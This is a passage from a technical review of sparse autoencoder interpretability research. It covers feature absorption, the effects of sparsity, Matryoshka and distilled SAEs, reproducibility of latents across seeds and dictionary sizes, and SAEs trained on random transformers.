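Absorption can also be partial. When Chanin and colleagues let the general feature's strength vary, its latent activated at 1.00 when the feature occurred alone at full strength, 0.22 when both features had strength 1, and 0 when the general feature's strength fell to 0.75. A merged column adds the two features in a fixed ratio, so the general latent adds the rest when the input contains more of the general feature than the merged column supplies. A weaker form of partial absorption appeared even when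 the specific feature occurred alone 5% of the time. TopK SAEs also showed absorption, even though they are trained without an L1 penalty.

### The first-letter task

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in language models using a spelling task, where the correct answer is always known. The model reads a few words with their first letters and then has to complete a line such as "dog has the first letter:". For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the residual stream at the word's token. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one direction, as a latent does, but learns from labelled examples.

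Most of the tests used Gemma 2 2B and the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Chanin and colleagues also trained their own SAEs on the first eight layers of Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. For each letter, they chose the latent whose encoder vector was most similar to the probe. They computed its F1 score, which combines precision (called specificity by Bricken and colleagues) with sensitivity and is 1 only if both are perfect. No SAE's latents matched the probes' average F1 score across letters.

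Latent 6510 at layer 3 detects words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It doesn't respond to "short". Latent 1085, which otherwise looks like an ordinary latent for variants of "short", is active instead. The cosine similarity between its decoder direction and the S probe is 0.12, about a fifth of the value for latent 6510. But latent 1085 is about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 is on the other S words in the same prompt, so it adds about as much of the S direction as latent 6510 does on those words.

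Removing latent 1085 greatly reduced the model's preference for the letter S, far more than removing any other latent did. The effect disappeared when Chanin and colleagues took the S direction out of the latent's decoder column before removing the latent. The model was therefore using the small S component of the "short" latent to spell the word. A researcher could easily overlook such a component in a list of cosine similarities.

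They counted a word as absorbed if it met four conditions:

- The probe identifies its first letter, but the latents for that letter are all silent.
- Another latent has the largest effect on the answer when removed.
- This effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0, measured as the correct letter's logit minus the average logit of the other letters.
- The latent's cosine similarity with the probe is above 0.025.

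The absorption rate is the number of such words divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly. Some letters have one latent for capitals and another for lower case, and the test requires all of a letter's latents to be inactive.

Absorption occurred in every SAE tested. The rate rose with dictionary size and sparsity, varied widely between letters, and had no clear pattern across layers. A badly placed threshold could also make a latent miss many of a letter's words, but the ablation requirement makes that explanation unlikely for the words in this count. The true rate is probably higher, because the test leaves out words on which the main latent is weakly active or several latents share the letter's direction. The test also stops at layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because after that layer attention has moved the first-letter information to the position where the model gives its answer,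 and changing the original word's activation vector has little effect.

Changing L0 (the average number of active latents) doesn't solve the problem. SAEs with a higher L0 tended to have latents that caught more of the right words but also fired on more wrong ones. Larger dictionaries made absorption worse in these tests, but Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) predict in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that lost general features return in even larger dictionaries if the sparsity is right.

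Chanin and colleagues also tried to edit the model's answers by switching off the latent for a word's true first letter and setting the latent for another letter to its usual activation. In the best SAEs, at layers 7 to 9, this substantially changed the answers on average, but it worked completely on some words and not at all on others. Absorption is one possible reason, since it can leave the true letter's latent inactive, and switching off an inactive latent changes nothing.

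### Too few active latents

Absorption requires a feature that never, or hardly ever, occurs without another, but a much weaker correlation is enough to corrupt decoder columns when the SAE has too few active latents. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) generated data from five features, two of which were active on average, and trained an SAE with an L0 of 1.8. They initialized the SAE with the correct dictionary, but training moved it away from that dictionary. The other features' columns each gained a positive component of feature 0 when it tended to occur with them, and a negative component when it tended not to.

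When an SAE has no active latent to spare for a feature, it can reduce its squared error by adding part of that feature to the decoder column of a correlated one. Suppose feature 0 has strength 1 when present, and is present in 60% of inputs that contain feature 1 and 20% of those that don't. To minimise squared error without a latent for feature 0, the SAE should reconstruct it at its average strength, which is 0.6 with feature 1 and 0.2 without it. The decoder bias can add 0.2 to every input, and the column for feature 1 can add the other 0.4. The column's contribution reduces the average squared error on inputs with feature 1 from 0.40 to 0.24. If the two percentages were swapped, the column would need a component of −0.4 along feature 0.

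Negative components are a problem because most pairs of topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative component of Harry Potter. Steering with it would needlessly push the model away from Harry Potter. They suspect this partly explains the disappointing results of steering with SAEs, but they did not test it.

The larger experiment had 50 features, with 11 active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered all the features. With an L0 of 5, every decoder column mixed features together. With an L0 of 18, some columns were mixed, but many were correct. Starting training with a higher L0 and reducing it to 11 did no lasting harm, but starting with a lower L0 left many columns wrong even after it reached 11.

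Researchers usually compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given L0. By that measure, the SAE with the correct directions would rank below the trained SAE in this experiment. With both at an L0 of 5, the correct SAE had a mean squared error of 4.88, while the trained one had 2.73. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the expected error, so training can reduce the error by moving slightly away from it.

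A language model's true L0 is unknown, so the test for mixing used the decoder itself. Columns that contain parts of the same features overlap more, which raises the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of columns. In the synthetic data, this average was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs with 32,768 latents for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200.

To see whether this marked a real loss of quality, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained classifiers on more than 100 labelled tasks, letting each classifier read only a few latents. These classifiers also worked best at an L0 of around 200. Many SAEs on Neuronpedia have an L0 below 100, which they consider too low. In Gemma 2 2B, however, the overlap between columns stayed near its minimum over a wide range, so the measure is better at ruling out bad values of L0 than at finding the best one. There may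 be no single best value, since at an L0 of 750 some latents seemed to be active too often and others not often enough.

On the first-letter task, individual latents had their best average F1 score at a lower L0, about 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma 2 2B and 50 to 100 in the second half. The two studies used different SAEs and different tasks. A classifier that reads 16 latents can combine several incomplete ones, while the F1 score for a letter depends on one latent. These results give little reason to treat 200 as the right L0 for every SAE or every use.

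### How far synthetic results carry over

Synthetic data are designed to meet the assumptions behind SAEs. The features are directions, few of them occur at once, and in most of these experiments they are at right angles to one another. If training produces wrong columns even under these favourable conditions, good reconstruction and high sparsity cannot guarantee correct columns in a language model. Success on synthetic data is less informative, because a language model may violate the assumptions, for example by representing the days of the week as a circle.

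The interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* is an early example of this limit. SAEs recovered the features of its synthetic data, but the results on a small language model differed enough that more experiments were needed.

Of the findings above, absorption has the most support in real models, because Chanin and colleagues found the pattern that the toy model predicted and confirmed by ablation that the language model uses the absorbed direction. The evidence about low L0 is indirect, because columns overlap more and classifiers get worse, as expected, but there is no list of true features to compare the columns with. The result for red triangles is the least certain. It comes from a two-dimensional case with four features and only four combinations, whereas language has far more possible combinations than a dictionary has columns.

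The toy experiments cannot show how common these errors are in a language model, because their frequency depends on which features occur together, and in synthetic data the experimenters choose that.

### Words with several meanings

Word meanings can also serve as known right answers for tests on real models. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,112 pairs of sentences from an existing dataset. The sentences in each pair share a word, which has the same meaning in both sentences in half of the pairs and different meanings in the other half. For example, "space" means one thing in a sentence about astronauts and another in "the space between his teeth". The shared word is a single token in GPT-2, so the model starts with the same embedding for it in both sentences.

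PS-Eval takes two sentences that share a word and finds the latent most active on that word in each. The two latents should be the same only if the word has the same meaning in both sentences. Minegishi and colleagues ran the test mainly on SAEs for layer 4 of GPT-2 small. Accuracy rose with dictionary size, then levelled off. ReLU SAEs had the highest F1 scores, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK, although researchers developed JumpReLU and TopK to reconstruct activations better at a given sparsity.

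This agrees with the warning in *Sparse but Wrong* about judging SAEs by reconstruction, but the F1 score is a weak measure here. An SAE whose most active latent depended only on the word and not on its meaning would be right on every same-meaning pair and wrong on all the others. Its accuracy would be 50%, but its F1 score would be 0.67.

Minegishi and colleagues also report specificity, the share of different-meaning pairs for which the most active latents differ. It was higher in deeper layers than in early ones, and higher for attention outputs than for the residual stream or MLP outputs. They conclude that the model separates meanings gradually and that attention contributes to this. That is plausible, since only attention brings in information from the rest of the sentence. But an SAE whose most active latent changed with every sentence would have a specificity of 100%, so specificity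 has to be read together with the results for same-meaning pairs.

PS-Eval also uses only the most active latent and ignores the rest. A latent for the word "space" could be the most active in both the astronomy and dentistry sentences while weaker latents correctly separated the two meanings. PS-Eval would count this as an error, even though the sum of the active latents distinguishes the meanings.

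### Matryoshka SAEs

One proposed remedy for absorption changes the training objective. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and require the first few to reconstruct the activation vector on their own. A larger group, which includes the first, must do the same, and so on up to the whole dictionary. The loss adds up the squared errors of all these reconstructions:

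loss = |x − x̂_1|² + |x − x̂_2|² + … + |x − x̂_n|²

Here x̂_1 uses only the smallest group of latents and x̂_n uses all of them. Training also limits or penalizes activity and includes the usual extra term for dead latents.

The earlier example shows how this discourages absorption. If the smallest group contains only the general latent, with column (1, 0), then an activation of 1 on the input (1, 1) leaves a squared error of 1 in the first reconstruction. With absorption, the latent is inactive on this input and the error is 2. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the loss and reduces the L1 term by 0.59 times its weight, so it lowers the total loss only if that weight is above 1.7.

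Bussmann and colleagues tested a standard SAE and a Matryoshka SAE on synthetic features arranged in a tree, where each feature could occur only with its parent. In the standard SAE, the latent for a parent did not activate when one of its children was present. In the Matryoshka SAE it stayed active, and the decoder columns matched the true features with only small extra components.

A natural example of absorption occurs in SAEs for a small language model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent responded to female words, including "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily". In a standard SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not respond to "Lily", which had its own latent.

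Bussmann and colleagues compared SAEs with an L0 of 40 on Gemma 2 2B. The Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption, and their columns overlapped less. They also did better at classification with a few latents and at removing a chosen concept. As the dictionary grew, their performance on such tasks often held steady or improved, while other designs got worse. However, they left slightly more of the activation vectors unexplained and took somewhat longer to train.

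A small group of latents can mix features because it has too few columns for all of them. The calculation for a low L0 applies here too. If the specific feature accompanies the general one a fifth of the time, the first reconstruction is most accurate with a column proportional to (1, 0.2), which includes some of the specific feature. The reconstructions that include a specific latent push the column back towards (1, 0). The small extra components in the tree experiment are consistent with a compromise between these two directions, though they could have other causes.

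### Distilling a core of latents

Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to improve Matryoshka SAEs by keeping only latents that matter to the language model's predictions and building new dictionaries around them. They started from a published Matryoshka SAE with about 65,000 latents for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. For each latent in its smallest group, they computed a score at many tokens:

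score = |f_i (g · d_i)|

The vector g is the gradient of the model's next-token loss, which tells us how fast the loss changes as the activation vector moves in each direction. The score therefore estimates how much the loss would change if the latent were absent. For example, if the activation is 4 and the rate along d_i is 0.05, the score is 0.2. Each latent's overall score was the 99th percentile of its scores over the sampled tokens, so a latent that was important only occasionally could still rank highly.

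They kept the smallest set of latents that accounted for 90% of the total score, copied this core's encoder vectors into a new SAE, and trained everything else from scratch. They repeated this for seven training cycles. The final core consists of the 197 latents selected after both of the last two cycles. As a check, they trained an SAE with a random core of the same size. Its core latents became almost completely inactive, while the distilled ones stayed in use.

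New SAEs built around the 197 latents matched or improved on ordinary Matryoshka SAEs in several tests from SAEBench, a standard set of SAE benchmarks. The gains were clearest for absorption and for RAVEL, which tests whether an intervention can change one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, without changing its other attributes. But automated interpretability scores dropped sharply in the SAEs with the fewest active latents.

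Finding the core takes a lot of compute because each of the seven cycles trains an SAE, and Martin-Linares and Ling ran further cycles to choose the sparsity. Once the core is found, training a new SAE with it takes no more compute than training an ordinary Matryoshka SAE. The main comparison is slightly uneven because the core latents did not count towards the limit on active latents, but a version that counted them showed similar trends. All of these results come from one layer of one model.

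The procedure preserves the core's encoder vectors, but each new SAE learns the decoder directions from scratch. A core latent therefore still responds to the same direction in the activation vector, while its threshold and the vector it adds to the reconstruction can change.

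## Whether other training runs and sizes find the same directions

Another SAE trained on the same activation vectors should find much the same directions if a dictionary lists the units that the language model uses. But if the dictionary is only one of many workable descriptions, two SAEs could reconstruct the vectors equally well with different directions. The 197 core latents of Martin-Linares and Ling can't show which is true, because every new SAE started with those latents' encoder vectors already frozen in place.

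*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) defines a set of units as canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are really composed of features, but they thought that finding similar features in different models suggested that features exist beyond any single model.

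### Matching the columns of two dictionaries

The order of an SAE's columns is arbitrary, so comparing two SAEs starts with matching their columns. The simplest rule matches each column of the first SAE to the most similar column of the second, provided their cosine similarity reaches a threshold. Two near-duplicates in the first SAE can then match the same column in the second. A stricter rule pairs the columns one to one so that total similarity is as high as possible. The choice makes little difference in practice. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tried both rules and got sets of matched latents that were 98% the same.

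Most studies match decoder directions from two sparse autoencoders if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. This is far above the roughly ±0.04 typical of random directions in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions. But matched directions can still differ considerably, because at a similarity of 0.7 they are about 45 degrees apart and only about half of one direction's squared length lies along the other.

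Researchers can also compare latents by their activations, counting a match if two latents rise and fall together over a large set of texts. This method mostly agrees with comparing decoder directions. For a pair of GPT-2 SAEs, Leask and colleagues found that above a cosine of 0.5, decoder similarity accounted for 87% of the variation in activation similarity. Researchers can compare SAEs trained on different models only by activations, because their decoder columns lie in different spaces. Peng and colleagues did this for two models, with 131,072 latents for each. About 11,000 latents (8%) matched at a correlation of 0.7, and about 27,000 (21%) matched at 0.5.

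### When a larger dictionary splits a latent

Bricken and colleagues reported that a broad latent in a small dictionary often splits into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, which is called feature splitting. Leask and colleagues cite an example in which one latent for base64 text split into three, one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 that encodes ASCII text. Similarly, a general latent for mathematical text split into latents for particular kinds of mathematics.

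A larger dictionary might only split a smaller dictionary's latents, describing the same content in finer detail, or it might also contain latents for things the smaller dictionary missed. To distinguish these cases, Leask and colleagues developed SAE stitching, which adds a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error.

Suppose the activation vector is (2, 1) and the smaller SAE has only the column (1, 0). It reconstructs the vector as (2, 0), with a squared error of 1. Adding a latent with column (0, 1) and activation 1 removes the error, so this latent is novel. Adding the larger SAE's own version of (1, 0), with activation 2, gives (4, 0) and raises the error to 5, because the same content counts twice. Such a latent, which Leask and colleagues call a reconstruction latent, can only replace its counterpart in the smaller SAE.

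"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested how adding latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one changes the reconstruction error. It used eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so it used the cosine similarity between decoder directions to predict each latent's effect. When latents from the second-smallest SAE were added to the smallest, those with no counterpart above 0.7 tended to reduce the error, while those with a closer counterpart tended to increase it. The threshold was 0.4 for two Gemma Scope SAEs, so a cosine similarity of 0.7 doesn't mean the same thing in every dictionary.

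By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE were novel. One responds to the phrase "make sure", and the nearest latents in the smallest SAE have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. Adding all the novel latents to the smallest SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. The second-smallest SAE's error is 18% lower than the smallest SAE's original error, so the novel latents account for roughly half of the difference.

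Nobody in this debate disputes that small dictionaries, such as an SAE with 768 latents, are incomplete. But Leask and colleagues also found novel latents in much larger SAEs, including the Gemma Scope SAE with 32,768 latents, which they compared with one half its size.

Swapping in the reconstruction latents usually lowered the number of active latents, as we would expect if one narrow latent can replace several broad ones. Some reconstruction latents had a high cosine similarity with more than one latent in the smaller SAE. This is hard to explain as splitting, because a split latent should resemble the one broad latent it came from. These latents look more like the merged columns for red triangles in the toy experiments.

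### Breaking one column into others

To look for merged columns, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder columns of the first. This meta-SAE takes each column d_i as input in place of an activation vector and reconstructs it as a sum of a few of its own columns. The first SAE had 49,152 latents, and the meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents, with an average of four active for each column. Each meta-latent therefore contributes to about 85 columns on average.

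A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system broke down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. To test whether the meta-latents' explanations are informative, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini the explanations of a latent's active meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent from five candidates. GPT-4o mini was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

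The meta-latents also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of a similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-SAE's columns with the closest columns from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction got only slightly worse. They conclude that the latents of large SAEs are often compositions of latents that smaller SAEs also find, and that no dictionary size gives a canonical set.

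The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder columns. The other 45% may be partly noise, but it may also include a direction specific to Einstein. Absorption makes this more plausible, because an Einstein column could contain part of a scientist direction, just as the column for "short" contained part of the S direction. A column that breaks down neatly shows that the SAE mixed directions, but the language model could still have a separate feature for Einstein.

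### Runs that differ only in their random seed

The strongest evidence against a unique dictionary comes from Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia 160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for each SAE and varied only the random seed that set its starting weights. They count a latent as shared if its encoder vector and its decoder direction both match the same latent in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

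The first two SAEs shared only 42% of their latents. In a set of nine, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

Many of the unshared latents have good explanations. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, with a detection score of 0.865. The latent paired with it in the other SAE has a cosine similarity of 0.10 to it and seems to respond to characters inside longer words. Shared latents scored higher on average, but a researcher who trains only one SAE will miss some interpretable latents that would appear with another seed.

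The overlap depends on how researchers train the SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries and in TopK SAEs with a higher K, and more after longer training. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty also overlapped more than TopK SAEs. This helps explain why Leask and colleagues, who used a sparsity penalty, found that 94% of latents had a match in another SAE of the same size. They also compared only the decoder columns, which makes matches easier to find.

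Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the loss, which has many local minima, so the starting weights affect which one training reaches. They also report, from correspondence with Google DeepMind, that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. Agreement among Gemma Scope SAEs is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent runs.

### The same space with different columns

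Two SAEs can capture the same content without having any matching directions. Suppose one SAE has the decoder columns (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), while another has (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) and (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔). Both sets are perpendicular unit vectors that span the same three dimensions, and both reconstruct (1, 1, 1) with three activations of 1. But the highest cosine between a column of one set and a column of the other is 0.67, so no columns match at a threshold of 0.7.

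Gerasimov and colleagues compared 96 SAEs for layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For each latent in one SAE, they computed the share of the other 95 SAEs that had a similar decoder column. The average share was about 75%, but few latents were close to it. Most reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Removing unstable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents to make up for their lower activity. The explanations of unstable latents were also more superficial, and 39% of them contained the word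 "substring", compared with 11% for stable latents.

The decoder columns of the unstable latents were concentrated in fewer dimensions, about 59% to 65% of the total, compared with 80% for the stable ones. Any two spaces of that size would overlap considerably, so overlap alone is weak evidence that different runs share a space. Stronger evidence is that the main directions of this space in one run closely approximated the unstable columns of other runs. Each SAE seems to cover roughly the same space but divide it into different directions.

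Gerasimov and colleagues then pooled columns from several runs, removed duplicates, and built a new SAE from those that reappeared most often. After a little more training, it reconstructed the activation vectors about as well as an ordinary SAE, so a dictionary can consist mostly of reproducible columns without losing accuracy. But further training made some columns less reproducible, so the unstable directions probably help somewhat with reconstruction.

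### The theory of atomic features

Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs differ between seeds and sizes, but argue that this is compatible with a single true dictionary. Their theory starts from an exact version of the linear representation hypothesis. In this version, every vector is a sum of at most K out of M directions, called atoms, with non-negative strengths, and no combination of up to 2K atoms comes close to cancelling out.

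The uniqueness theorem also assumes that every possible set of K atoms occurs together and that their strengths vary freely. Under these assumptions, any exact dictionary, meaning one that reproduces every vector exactly, must use at least K entries on some vectors. If an exact dictionary has M entries, the same as the number of atoms, and never uses more than K at a time, its entries must be the atoms themselves. An exact dictionary with fewer than M entries must use at least 2K of them on some vectors. For example, if there are 100,000 atoms and at most 50 are active at once, an exact dictionary with 90,000 entries would sometimes need 100 or more.

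Free variation in strength rules out merged columns. A single "blue square" column fixes the ratio of blue to square, so it can't exactly reproduce a vector where the blue is strong and the square is weak.

The theorem describes what follows if atoms exist, but doesn't prove that they do. Peng and colleagues admit that such a strong conclusion could count as evidence against the hypothesis. The theorem's assumptions are also demanding. Features that exclude one another, or that never occur without a more general one, violate the richness condition. The toy model with red triangles breaks another assumption, because its two colours point in opposite directions and cancel out. The theorem also doesn't cover dictionaries with more than M entries that use K or more at a time.

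Real SAEs are probably smaller than the full set of atoms and never reproduce the vectors exactly. The second result, the recovery principle, deals with this case. It assumes that the SAE has the right sparsity and a loss within a constant factor of the best possible, that strengths are well spread out, and that no atom nearly always accompanies another. It then guarantees that an SAE with m latents recovers every atom i for which

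p_i ≥ C × T(m)

where p_i is the share of inputs that contain atom i, and T(m) is the sum of these shares over all atoms outside the m most common. The constant C does not depend on m or M. As m grows, T(m) shrinks and the guarantee covers more atoms, starting with the most common.

Peng and colleagues call the guarantee fairly weak. T(m) is also the average number of atoms per input from outside the m most common. The constant in the published proof is well above 1, so if the average text contains even one such atom, the condition requires a share above 100% and the theorem guarantees nothing. In simulations with known atoms, Peng and colleagues' SAEs recovered far more atoms than the theorem guarantees. The theorem doesn't predict any of the percentages in the tests below, so they test only the general idea.

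A third theorem covers hierarchies in which a general feature, the parent, is active whenever either of its two more specific children is. It guarantees that a large enough SAE has a separate latent for each of the three features, and that each latent is active on the right inputs. The latents' columns can still differ from the atoms, because an SAE can subtract some of the parent's direction from a child's column and compensate with a higher activation of the parent latent.

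### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on the vectors that two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, produced for about 90 million texts. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, which a search system can compare with the vectors of other texts. The results may not carry over to the residual stream in the middle of a text-generating model, because later layers use it for further computation. Peng and colleagues suggest residual streams as a natural next test.

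In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of the Gemini columns and 69.4% of the Nemotron columns had a match above 0.7 in each of the five larger SAEs. Latents that were active on more texts were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts. The shares depend on sparsity, falling to 58.7% for Gemini and 63.6% for Nemotron when the 4,096-latent SAEs had a K of 128 instead of 32.

**Across training data.** Peng and colleagues compared SAEs with 16,384 latents trained on five mixtures of text. Between 26% and 59% of the decoder columns matched from one mixture to another. At most 15% of principal components (the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most) matched, and usually almost none did. Principal components are an easy baseline to beat, since those with nearly equal variance can rotate freely when the data change slightly. One mixture also contains all the texts of the other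 four, which should raise the agreement in pairs that include it.

Peng and colleagues looked for latents that detect the first letters of words, the countries and continents of cities, and groups of organisms from kingdom to genus. Average F1 scores at every level of these hierarchies were highest in the SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. Some latents for the broader categories disappeared at intermediate SAE sizes and returned at larger ones. The table gives the share of words with each two-letter beginning that activated the best latent for words beginning with "a" in each Gemini SAE.

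| Latents in the SAE | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 latents, the SAE had separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as", and each of their decoder columns contained part of the "a" direction. Peng and colleagues call such mixed columns molecules and explain the pattern with an example about pets. An SAE with one latent available for dogs, cats and pets in general uses it for all pets. With two, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", and no latent covers all pets. With three, it can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately.

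However, the parent's disappearance may have more to do with sparsity than with size. The smaller SAEs had a lower K, and the dip went away when Peng and colleagues raised it to 128, the K of the largest SAEs. This fits the evidence that too low an L0 produces mixed columns. Because K rose along with size, the return of the "a" latent doesn't isolate the effect of extra latents.

Molecules would also explain the meta-SAE results. On this view, the Einstein column contains scientists and Germany because the SAE was too small or too sparse to separate them. As support, Peng and colleagues report that the median cosine between columns for different word beginnings was 0.144 in the SAE with 32,768 latents and 0.008 in the one with 131,072. But K also doubled between these two SAEs, so the drop may not be due to size alone.

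### Where the two sides disagree

Peng and colleagues also retrained three of their Gemini SAEs with a new seed. The results are closer to their opponents' than the framing suggests. The figures below all use a cosine threshold of 0.7.

| Study | Source of the vectors | Latents | Matched in another run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 small, residual stream | various | 94% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | about 75% |
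| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, MLP | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, MLP | 131,000 | 30% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embeddings | 512 | 91.8% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embeddings | 4,096 | 87.0% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embeddings | 32,768 | 54.5% |

Paulo and Belrose, like Peng and colleagues, found that the share of matched latents falls as dictionaries grow. Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAEs "seem to diverge, rather than converge, with increasing scale". But the number of matched latents in the Gemini SAEs rose from 470 to 3,564 to 17,856. A larger dictionary has more reproducible columns, but also more columns that depend on the seed. Both groups also found that the columns most likely to recur tend to belong to frequently active latents.

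The two accounts conflict over the tail. If Peng and colleagues are right, the tail's columns are unstable because the SAE is too small or has the wrong sparsity, and these columns should settle on rarer atoms in a larger SAE. If the tail instead consists of regions with no preferred set of columns, as the results of Gerasimov and colleagues suggest, adding latents will only divide those regions in more ways.

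To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to train autoencoders with several seeds at each of many sizes, on the residual stream of a text-generating model, and tune sparsity separately from size. They could then track latents of a fixed rarity, such as those active on about one token in 10,000. The atomic theory predicts that the share of these latents that recur in other runs will rise towards 100% as the dictionaries grow. If the share levels off well below that, the rest of the dictionary is one description among many. Training a meta-SAE on the same dictionaries would test the claim about Einstein, because the meta-SAE should explain less of the decoder columns as molecules break up into atoms.

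Even complete agreement between runs would not prove that the columns are the model's own features. SAEs of the same design are all trained to favour sparse descriptions in the same way, so they can all make the same mistake, as they did with the coloured shapes. Disagreement between seeds is direct evidence against treating an individual column as a unit of the model. The existing seed controls for the atomic theory cover only one embedding model and dictionaries of up to 32,768 latents, so they don't show whether the tail settles in larger dictionaries, as it should under the theory.

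## Comparison with random networks, neurons and simpler methods

A latent that activates mainly on one kind of text may reflect the structure of text more than anything the language model has learned. Most words and topics appear in only a small fraction of sentences, so text is sparse before a network processes it. An SAE might recover that structure even from the activation vectors of a network with random weights. Researchers can train the same kind of SAE on such a network to see how much the model's training contributes.

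### SAEs trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this for models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models. They trained TopK SAEs with a K of 32 on the residual streams of five versions of each model:

| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
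|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Randomised, embeddings kept | Trained | Random |
| Fully randomised | Random, but fixed for each token | Random |
| Step 0 | Pythia's own starting values | Pythia's own starting values |
| Noise control | New random vector at every occurrence | Trained |

In the two randomised versions, each random matrix has the same mean and variance as the trained matrix it replaces, so the weights keep their typical size. In the noise control, a word such as "cat" gets a different vector each time it occurs, so no latent can learn to detect it. Explanations should therefore do no better than guessing.

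Heap and colleagues had a language model explain 100 latents from each SAE. They scored the explanations mainly by fuzzing, in which a scorer judges whether the right tokens are marked. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The SAEs also reconstructed the activation vectors of trained and random models about equally well. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower, which agrees with Bricken and colleagues, whose scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. The scores therefore seem to stop being a useful check in larger models, where researchers rely on them most.

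The trained and random versions did differ in how many different tokens activated a latent. Heap and colleagues took each latent's strongest examples, computed the share p_t of its total activation that fell on each token t, and calculated the entropy:

H = −(p_1 ln p_1 + p_2 ln p_2 + …)

A latent that is active only on "ice" has an entropy of 0. One that activates equally on "ice", "cold", "frost" and "winter" has an entropy of ln 4, or about 1.39. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models. It was generally lower in the random models and did not rise in the same way, because most of their latents responded to one or a few tokens. Latents like these get good fuzzing scores because an explanation such as "the word ice" is easy to write and apply.

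Entropy is only a rough sign of abstraction. The noise control had consistently high entropy, although its latents detected nothing. A latent for "space" in the astronomical sense would have an entropy of 0, even though the model has to use the rest of the sentence to identify that meaning.

Heap and colleagues offer two possible reasons why a random network's activations look so orderly. One is that the network preserves sparse structure in its input. If an activation vector is a sum of a few directions, x = z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + …, then multiplying it by any matrix W gives

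Wx = z_1 (W d_1) + z_2 (W d_2) + …

The strengths z are unchanged and still mostly zero, so an SAE can learn the new directions W d_i just as it could have learned the old ones. The identity of the current token is sparse because only one token from the vocabulary is present at each position. A random embedding preserves this sparsity as long as it always gives each token the same vector.

The other possible explanation is that random networks create sparse structure. Heap and colleagues generated toy data from sparse features and, separately, Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance, then passed each through a random two-layer MLP. Before the MLP, SAEs needed far fewer active latents to reconstruct the toy data than the noise. After it, the difference was small, so the MLP's output was fairly sparse for both inputs. They leave open which explanation matters more in transformers.

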